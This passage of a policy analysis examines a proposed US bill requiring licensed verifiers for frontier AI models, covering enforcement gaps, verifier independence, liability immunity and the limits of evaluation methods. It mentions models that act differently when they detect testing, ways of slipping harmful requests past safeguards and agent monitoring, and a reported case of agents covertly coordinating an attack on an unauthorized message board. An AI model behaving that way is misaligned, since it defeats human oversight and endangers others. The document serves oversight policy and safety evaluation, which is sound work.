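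Some kind of balancing is still defensible, because any useful model carries some risk and a standard of zero risk would ban them all. Balancing also lets a verifier accept more risk from a model that helps to develop vaccines than from one that only writes advertisements. King considers the scheme's flexibility its greatest virtue, since Congress would not have to update a list of technical standards whenever AI changed. But verifiers will share the "one public standard" that Fathom praised only if the Under Secretary settles the main assumptions. The rules should at least specify whose benefits count, what to compare a new model with and how to treat small chances of enormous harm.

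### What a company would have to do about a bad report

A company that received a bad report would have to answer it, but the bill imposes no general duty to fix the problem. The penalties in section 5 apply if a company fails to hire a verifier, withholds access, misses a report or publication, or materially misleads the Under Secretary in a post-assessment report. They do not apply if a company fails the benefit-against-risk test or rejects the verifier's advice. Because a release needs no prior approval, the company in the example could launch a more capable model on 2 August, the day after its bad report.

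Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the same weakness in the June draft. He warned that a developer who hired an auditor and provided the required access might not have to do anything meaningful about the auditor's recommendations. He also noted that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix this. The July bill didn't clearly do so. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Bullock called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it still had some flaws.

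Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. The objection is right about the decision but less accurate about the analysis, at least for the very largest developers, because a licensed verifier would make its own judgment. For smaller developers, no outsider would have to do the analysis.

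The sponsors apparently knew that companies might ignore good advice. If a client's model fails the test, the verifier could keep its license under the licensing rules by showing that it had recommended an adequate fix and that the model failed because the client didn't make it. This is fair to the verifier, but the client faces no matching penalty.

The Under Secretary might be able to fill the gap with regulations. The licensing rules must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which seems to cover corrective action by developers. Everywhere else in the bill's provisions on verification, corrective action means something a developer does to reduce risk. Section 5 also extends "corrective action obligations" to internal use, which would make little sense if developers had none. A developer could still argue that the licensing provision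 means corrective action by verifiers, since it appears in a list of rules about them and only they have licenses to lose. Even if that argument failed, the provision would be a weak basis for ordering a company to withdraw a product. Bullock points out that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language, and recommends a clear enforcement provision in the statute.

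It might be safer to use the framework, which developers must obey. The Under Secretary could try to require every developer to explain in its framework how it will respond to a verifier's findings and who can overrule them. A developer that promised to suspend access after a negative opinion would then have to do so. But the rule would have to be specific enough to exclude vague promises, which would make it easier to challenge in court.

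Publicity would also put some pressure on a company. A bank or hospital might hesitate to buy a model after its verifier called the safeguards inadequate, and an insurer might charge more. If the model later caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers would try to show a jury that the company had known about the problem and done nothing. These pressures could be a stronger incentive than a fine of $1 million a day. They would be weaker for an internal model with no customers, or if redactions made the criticism hard to understand.

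King approves of letting the government intervene only when catastrophe is imminent. There are good reasons not to make every recommendation binding, since verifiers will make mistakes and it would be troubling for one private company to decide whether another may sell its product. But the bill could give the Under Secretary the final word instead. A company would have to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal, and the Under Secretary could order the change if the explanation was poor. That would meet Fathom's request for ways to act before a danger becomes imminent.

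### Referral to the Secretary of Commerce

The bill has a faster procedure for the worst findings. If a verifier determines that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this is the only mandatory route to such an order, that it exists only for the top tier, and that the Secretary does not have to act.

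The verifier's 72-hour deadline starts when it makes its determination, whereas a developer's deadline for reporting an incident starts when it learns the facts. A verifier could therefore find alarming test results and debate them for three weeks without missing its deadline. The bill should use the same starting point for both deadlines.

The verifier would also have to decide whether a catastrophic risk is "imminent," which the bill defines as "present or impending." In the example of the hacking model, a verifier could call the danger present because any customer could use the model for an attack today. It could also decide that nothing was imminent because it knew of nobody planning an attack. If it decided the risk was not imminent, its findings would go through the ordinary monthlong exchange of reports. The verifier could refer violations of section 5 to the Attorney General and participating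 state attorneys general at any time, but a developer's rejection of its advice would not by itself be a violation.

A more serious problem is that the duty to refer depends on the benefit-against-risk test. Suppose a verifier finds an immediate 3% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is about $4 billion, so a model with $5 billion in benefits passes, and the verifier has no duty to tell the Secretary. An emergency order from the Secretary, by contrast, requires an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the model's benefits. The Secretary could therefore have good grounds to stop a model but not hear about them from the verifier for months. Congress could fix this by requiring verifiers to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find and leaving the Secretary to consider the benefits.

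## Would verifiers be independent of the companies that pay them?

A verifier that reported an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce would be reporting on its own customer. The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" a licensed verifier, so the developer would choose the verifier and negotiate and pay the fee.

Suppose a verifier has two clients that each pay it $20 million a year. If it calls one client's safeguards inadequate and that client moves to a rival, the verifier loses half its income. It would struggle to replace the client, because only about five companies would need a verifier. The risk of losing a client can affect a report even if no client threatens to leave. A developer also has reason to prefer a lenient verifier, since it could show a clean report to customers, insurers and perhaps a jury. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy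 and Technology warn in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

The bill has no rule about dismissing a verifier. If a developer switched verifiers after a bad report, the Under Secretary would at least notice, because the Under Secretary would already have received the report and the developer's next filing would name the new verifier. But the developer wouldn't have to explain the switch.

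These verifiers would not be third parties by one common definition. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" if it has none, for example because a government appointed it. They add that the line is often blurred in practice. The bill's verifiers would fall somewhere in between because they would have a federal license and a public standard to follow.

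Many existing AI evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost $400,000 in tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that OpenAI paid for the credits. METR still published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents, so this kind of dependence doesn't always lead to a lenient report. Today, an evaluator that annoys a company may not get access to its next model. The bill would remove that pressure by giving a licensed verifier a legal right of access for as long as the company remained its client.

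### Getting and losing a license

An organization applying for a license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

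The bill doesn't define verifiers' independence from AI companies. Verifiers would have to take money from AI companies, because all their clients would be AI companies, so independence presumably refers to their owners, investors, managers and staff. The Under Secretary would have to decide which ties matter. The licensing rules would require verifiers to report their sources of funding and revenue and to "self-audit" their personnel and leadership. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee had objected to similar self-auditing in SB 813.

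The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- the verifier's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the verifier departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work
- a material change compromised its independence from the industry
- models it verified failed the benefit-against-risk test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make
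- new technology had made its methods obsolete
- it failed to comply with its obligations under section 5

The fourth ground for revoking a license discourages leniency, because a verifier could lose its license for keeping quiet about a weakness. Verifiers might respond with long lists of warnings, but that would be better than silence. The Commerce Department would still have to discover that the model had failed the test, and the bill doesn't require it to inspect verifiers on any schedule. The bill also sets no expiry date for licenses, so there would be no automatic review unless the Under Secretary created one.

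Revocation is also a drastic penalty. The bill provides fines for developers but not for verifiers, even for a knowing misrepresentation, although making false statements to the government can be a crime under other laws. Read literally, the last ground would require revocation for a supplemental report filed a day late. General federal law would soften this, since it normally gives a license holder notice and a chance to correct a fault first. But an Under Secretary with only two or three licensed verifiers would hesitate to revoke a license over a moderately bad report. Fines, public reprimands and a temporary ban on new clients would give the Under Secretary lesser penalties for such cases.

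The Under Secretary would have to write procedures for forming panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licenses. A panel of biologists, for example, could notice that an applicant's test of whether a model would help with toxins was superficial. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to convene a panel or follow its advice. It also has no conflict-of-interest rules for panelists, who might well have worked for a developer or a verifier.

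The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number and capacity of licensed verifiers, their independence from the industry, and the barriers to new ones, and it would recommend changes. This is a useful outside check because the office answers to Congress, not to the Commerce Department. But the office could not discipline a verifier, and its first report might have little to examine. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027 and the first verifier got its license a year later, as in the earlier timetable, the report would be due the same day.

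### Rules in the bill and rules left for later

The rules on money are more explicit for compliance auditors, who have the easier job, than for licensed verifiers.

| | Compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest between it and the developer | Banned | Left to regulation |
| Fee that depends on the findings | Banned | Left to regulation |
| Conflicts of interest | Must describe them in its report | Must certify that it has none, as regulations define them |
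| Sources of funding | No rule | Must report them, with details left to regulation |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | Ordinary law | Near-total immunity |

The sponsors may have assumed that the Under Secretary would extend the two bans to verifiers, and the power to write conflict-of-interest rules is broad enough for that. But a later administration could weaken a regulation without a vote in Congress. Copying both bans from section 4 into section 5 would take two sentences.

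Neither ban would solve the main problem. Even if a developer pays a fixed fee this year, it can hire a different verifier next year, so verifiers have an incentive to write favorable reports in order to be hired again.

The companies' own voluntary arrangements are even vaguer. In an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies agreed to use an "independent external auditor" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define independence, who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is correct. Desai also raised the case of an evaluator that helped design the controls it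 later examines. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would similarly recommend fixes and then judge whether the developer's response was adequate. That is hard to avoid, but selling the developer consulting services to carry out the fixes would be much worse. The bill also leaves it to regulation whether verifiers may do this.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. It also calls for several organizations to evaluate each company and to be able to publish their disagreements. The FRONTIER Act would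 require only one verifier per developer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the group, argues that its more detailed standard, AEF-1, has serious gaps. It misses recent employment and pending job offers, is lenient about family ties, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, Andy leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers Andy a job at four times his salary.

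The example is a caricature, but the ties it exaggerates are common in a small field. In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that the head of Guidelight, one of the organizations he examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. But former employees may be unusually good at finding a company's weaknesses, and some leave because they disapprove of it. A ban on everyone who has worked in the industry would probably exclude many of the best candidates. A more practical rule would ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in developers, from discussing a job with a client during an assessment, and from taking a job with that client for a year or two afterward. Donors should at least be subject to disclosure rules. The bill's funding rules would reveal who gave the money, but the Under Secretary would have to separately require donors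 to disclose their investments in AI companies.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a verifier approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, the victims could almost never sue the verifier. The U.S. House text would make a licensed verifier immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for loss arising from the catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. Section 5 would not give the developer this immunity.

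The only exception is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". If an attack destroyed $5 billion of property without killing or seriously injuring anyone, its victims would have no claim against the verifier, even if its assessment was dishonest.

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. To win, a victim would have to prove that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The 2005 law says this test is stricter than recklessness. It also set up a compensation fund for people injured by the protected products, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

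Suppose a verifier's lead officer learns that a model can break into power companies' networks and leaves this out of the report to keep the client. An attack using the model then kills 60 hospital patients. To meet the definition, their families would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. Although the officer clearly acted wrongly, the third part of the definition might still defeat the claim if a deadly attack had seemed unlikely at the time. The families could not demand the verifier's internal documents until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. Without those documents, they might never learn what the officer knew. A verifier that had followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations would win automatically, but this officer could not rely on that defense.

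There is a reasonable case for giving verifiers some protection from liability. If a verifier earns $20 million a year from a client, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $20 billion judgment has an expected cost equal to the fee. Insurance against such a loss would be expensive or unavailable, and few organizations would enter the market without protection. Those that did might protect themselves by condemning every model, or by writing reports too vague for anyone to hold them to. A verifier also doesn't build the model or decide to release it, so it seems fair for the developer to bear most of the cost.

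The case for immunity this broad is much weaker. Bankruptcy already limits what a verifier's owners can lose in a huge lawsuit. The bill would also remove legal pressure that could offset the pressure from clients. An insurer that might have to pay for careless assessments would want to check a verifier's methods, and lawsuits can uncover documents that a regulator never requested. California legislative staff objected on similar grounds to the first version of SB 813, which protected developers.

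Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee from the developer, and remove the cap for gross negligence or an undisclosed conflict of interest. In the example, the cap would be $200 million. That would be enough to make a verifier's owners and insurers care about the quality of its work, though it would not compensate most victims of a catastrophe.

### The Gujarat experiment

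The most direct evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification if it filed inaccurate reports.

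In practice, auditors competed on price. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which for most of the plants was less than the estimated cost of doing the work. Some auditors presumably never took all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, into a new system, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds studies of development programs. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

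1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the staff would check.
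4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had independent staff repeat readings at a sample of the other plants, so they could check auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely, which lowered the rate to about 6%.

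Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly about the plants they had been assigned than about those that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the new system, a modest reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

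This last result depends on penalties. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a plant because of a bad report, but the FRONTIER Act has no penalty for failing an assessment. More honest verifiers would give the government better information but might not change what developers do. But a developer with less to fear from a bad report also has less reason to look for a lenient verifier.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. They found some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The biggest difference from AI is that a second person can check a smoke reading by measuring the same chimney, whereas two verifiers could honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

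### Enron and the rating agencies

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron in the previous year. Andersen was famous and had a valuable reputation to protect, but this did not prevent the audit failure, and the firm went out of business soon afterward.

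When a reader compared AI assessors to Andersen, Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that Redwood mostly isn't in this position, and that losing its official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its survival. The same loss would threaten the survival of a licensed verifier whose income came entirely from two developers.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board, a private nonprofit corporation that decides who may perform audits, investigates firms and fines them. It also restricted the other services an auditor could sell to a company it audits and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission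 wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

The FRONTIER Act has the licensing part of this system but not the fines, the limits on other services or the role for independent directors. The directors' role would be easy to add, since the companies that signed the September accord each agreed to have a board committee review auditors' reports. The same committee could hire the verifier, which would take that decision away from the managers who want to release the model, though the directors would still care about the company's profits.

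Research on credit ratings suggests that conflicts of interest can affect judgments even when nobody falsifies a number. A 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, examined one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business of selling them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the one paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Rating debt is closer to judging an AI model than measuring smoke is, because both involve estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

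### Would competition keep verifiers honest?

Supporters of regulatory markets would reply that a verifier has far more to lose than one client, since it would lose all its business under the bill if the government revoked its license. They would add that a few careful firms might come to dominate the market because customers and insurers trusted their reports. Fathom made part of this argument when it welcomed the bill. The Gujarat results partly support it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the higher fees in the new system may have made auditors more honest by giving them more to lose if the regulator decertified them.

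But Gujarat's old system also allowed decertification, and more than a quarter of its audits were false. The threat did little because the regulator rarely checked the reports. The risk of losing a license deters bad work only if that work is likely to be discovered, so the reply depends on close supervision by an office that the bill gives no budget.

Competition over quality also requires buyers to be able to recognize quality. Much of the evidence behind a verifier's report would be secret. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for an assessor turning private facts into a conclusion that outsiders can't check. An insurer reading two favorable, heavily redacted reports would have trouble telling which verifier had done better work. The developer would know, but it might prefer the verifier that had done worse work.

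### Other ways to choose and pay a verifier

Assigning verifiers is the most direct remedy, because a developer couldn't choose or dismiss its own verifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help finance them from industry fees and assign them to companies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system in finance, with a board assigning rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law only called for a study.

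With about five developers and perhaps three verifiers, assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, and the government would have to consider expertise and security. Officials could also misuse the power by sending a hostile verifier to a company the president disliked. A lottery among all qualified verifiers would make that harder. The Under Secretary probably couldn't introduce assignment by regulation, because the bill makes the developer responsible for retaining a verifier.

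Pooled funding would complement assignment. If five developers each paid $30 million a year into a fund, it would have $150 million for verifiers, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for one day. The fund could pay verifiers a fixed fee high enough to cover thorough work, which would prevent the price competition that ruined audits in Gujarat. The federation's proposed fee is opt-in, but a fund for mandatory verification should be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could withdraw its money by leaving. The bill already charges large developers a fee, but only to cover registration costs.

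The evidence for rotation is weaker, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports. A verifier that must leave one client still wants to seem agreeable to the next, and a new verifier needs time to understand a developer's systems. A fixed term that the developer couldn't end early would probably help more. With a three-year contract, a verifier could report problems in the first year without losing the second year's fee.

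Government inspectors would have no clients to please. Nuclear power plants have them permanently on site. But Gujarat introduced private audits because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing, and government inspectors can face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. Inspectors skilled enough to do the whole job would also be scarce and expensive.

Re-checking a sample of private verifiers' work would need far fewer people. Five developers each producing two reports a year would make ten reports, so Gujarat's rate of 20% would mean two re-checks a year. The Under Secretary could start without further legislation, because the bill allows extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. Two re-checks a year would be too few for reliable statistics about each verifier, but a verifier that knew its work might be re-checked would have a reason to keep good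 records and run the tests it described.

The government could also test the verifiers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a national laboratory could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability and ask each verifier to assess it. If a verifier missed the ability, the government would learn of the weakness before any real model did harm. Leniency would be harder to detect this way, because a verifier might work more carefully when it suspected a test and had no paying client. The test would be most useful if a developer agreed to submit the altered model as its own.

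## Can today's evaluation methods support the judgments the bill asks for?

Even a verifier with no reason to please its client is limited by its methods. The methods available in 2026 can show that a model is dangerous or a safeguard is weak, but they are much worse at showing that a model is safe. None can measure the chance of a catastrophe, which the bill's adequacy test depends on.

To apply that test, a verifier would have to find out what a developer's models can do, whether the safeguards around them hold, and whether the company's governance works in practice.

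### What a model can do

Evaluators test a model's abilities with sets of questions, practical tasks such as breaking into a mock company network, and trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. A success is strong evidence of an ability, because a model that breaks into the network once is able to do it, however often it failed before.

A failure proves much less than a success. A model with a 5% success rate on a hacking task would still fail 20 attempts in a row more than a third of the time, but an attacker who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even that result would apply only to the task, tools and time limit in the test.

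Those conditions matter a great deal. A model usually does better with well-designed software around it, more computation and instructions from someone who knows its quirks. Evaluators call the search for the best conditions "elicitation". They can't be sure they have found them, because an attacker may later find a better method or combine the model with tools that didn't exist at the time of the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that need sophisticated elicitation among the things a few weeks of testing can't detect. Some models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better or perform worse than they otherwise would.

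A test can also measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, warns that a test about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and that a hacking contest may mostly reward puzzle-solving. Designing tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*.

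### Whether safeguards hold

Evaluators test safeguards mainly by attacking them. They try to persuade a model to do what it was trained to refuse, get prohibited requests past its filters, or get an AI agent to do something forbidden without triggering the company's monitoring.

These attacks are good at finding weaknesses. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the evaluator had access similar to an employee's.

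A failed attack shows only that a particular team couldn't get through in the time it had. This is still useful if the team was better than most criminals, but it is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence agency would fail too.

A good result also becomes outdated quickly. A company can change a filter, connect a model to a new tool or send some customers to a different version without retraining anything. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They also warn that an evaluator may examine a company's best-protected product and miss a riskier one, such as an internal research model, and that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may still help with it if someone splits the plan into many harmless-looking requests.

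### Whether governance works

To assess governance, a verifier would read internal documents, interview staff and check a sample of past decisions. For example, it could find out whether managers saw the test results before a release and whether anyone overruled the safety team. This is the part of the job most like a financial audit, so verifiers could borrow many of the methods they need.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it performs under stress. Reviewers can still catch bad reasoning in these documents, such as treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist. But a review of past decisions can't establish whether executives would hold back a very profitable model next year.

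Evaluators have had little practice making the judgments the bill asks for. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessments concentrated on models and rarely covered a company's safeguards, practices or safety culture.

### From test results to a probability

A verifier with good answers on all of these subjects would still need to use them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. For an attack with a biological weapon, it could multiply the number of groups likely to try by the chance that a group gets past the safeguards, and then by the chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed. The numbers below are invented.

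| | Low estimate | High estimate | Best source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that try in a year | 2 | 20 | Intelligence agencies |
| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 1% | 10% | Attacks on the safeguards |
| Chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed | 1% | 10% | Tests of ability, in part |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 5 | |

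Each high estimate is only ten times the low one, but the results differ by a factor of about a thousand. The model in the earlier example, with $5 billion in benefits, passed if the chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people was no more than about 1 in 27. It would therefore pass easily on the low estimate and fail badly on the high one. Better tests could narrow two of the ranges, but a private verifier would have little evidence about how many groups want to attack.

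A verifier could make more defensible judgments if the Under Secretary's rules turned the adequacy test into narrower questions, such as whether a skilled team could get useful help with a dangerous toxin within 500 hours. The government would still have to make the hardest judgment, which is how much risk remains if the safeguards hold for that long.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence people can place in an auditor's conclusions. Their authors include staff of METR and Fathom, though the paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim. It set out these levels in January 2026:

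| Level | Length and access | What an auditor can catch | What an auditor can miss | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through a programming interface, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit, any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
| 2: moderate | Months; deeper access to models, logs, internal documents and staff | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed models, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
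| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

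The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon. The paper recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low, because the tokens alone for METR's narrow investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost as much as the paper's estimate for a level 1 audit.

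The FRONTIER Act doesn't name a level of assurance, but its access rights, twice-yearly reports and duty to withdraw outdated findings come closest to level 3. It falls short of that level on funding, because Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay for a level 3 audit. A verifier might also satisfy the bill with level 2 work, and readers of its report couldn't easily tell the difference. The Under Secretary could solve this by setting a minimum level and requiring verifiers to state in each report which level they reached.

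The levels mainly concern whether an auditor has the facts about a company right, so a higher level would not settle whether a model is safe enough. An auditor at level 4 could be nearly certain that a developer had hidden nothing and still have no idea whether the chance of an attack was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment published in 2026 was METR's study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

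METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and METR couldn't determine why. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

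METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's conclusion that it observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Access to Anthropic's private risk report made a real difference to METR's assessment. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was more hesitant, giving a central estimate of slightly under 2 times but adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's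 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That possibility would have been hard to notice from the public report alone.

The public still can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where experts might disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act,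 the Under Secretary would at least receive the full assessment.

The assessment gives some idea of how precise a good verifier could be. METR had months of access and plenty of data on something that had already happened, but its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A verifier under the bill would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, so its range would probably be much wider.

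### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had a harder task at OpenAI, where they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The team of two METR employees and a Redwood contractor spent six days on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

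According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could do little to test what they read. They couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't reproduce its behavior under different conditions. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Because of these limits and the agreement not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, the investigators could explain a good deal about what the agents under investigation did but much less about whether the company could have stopped them.

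A licensed verifier would have a strong claim to both kinds of access that the investigators lacked. Time would be a bigger problem, since a few people can't read millions of records, whatever access the law gives them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because investigators who already know a company's systems can respond to an incident much faster. They call for detailed public reports at least every three months, whereas the bill's reports could be six months apart.

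### Access that depends on goodwill

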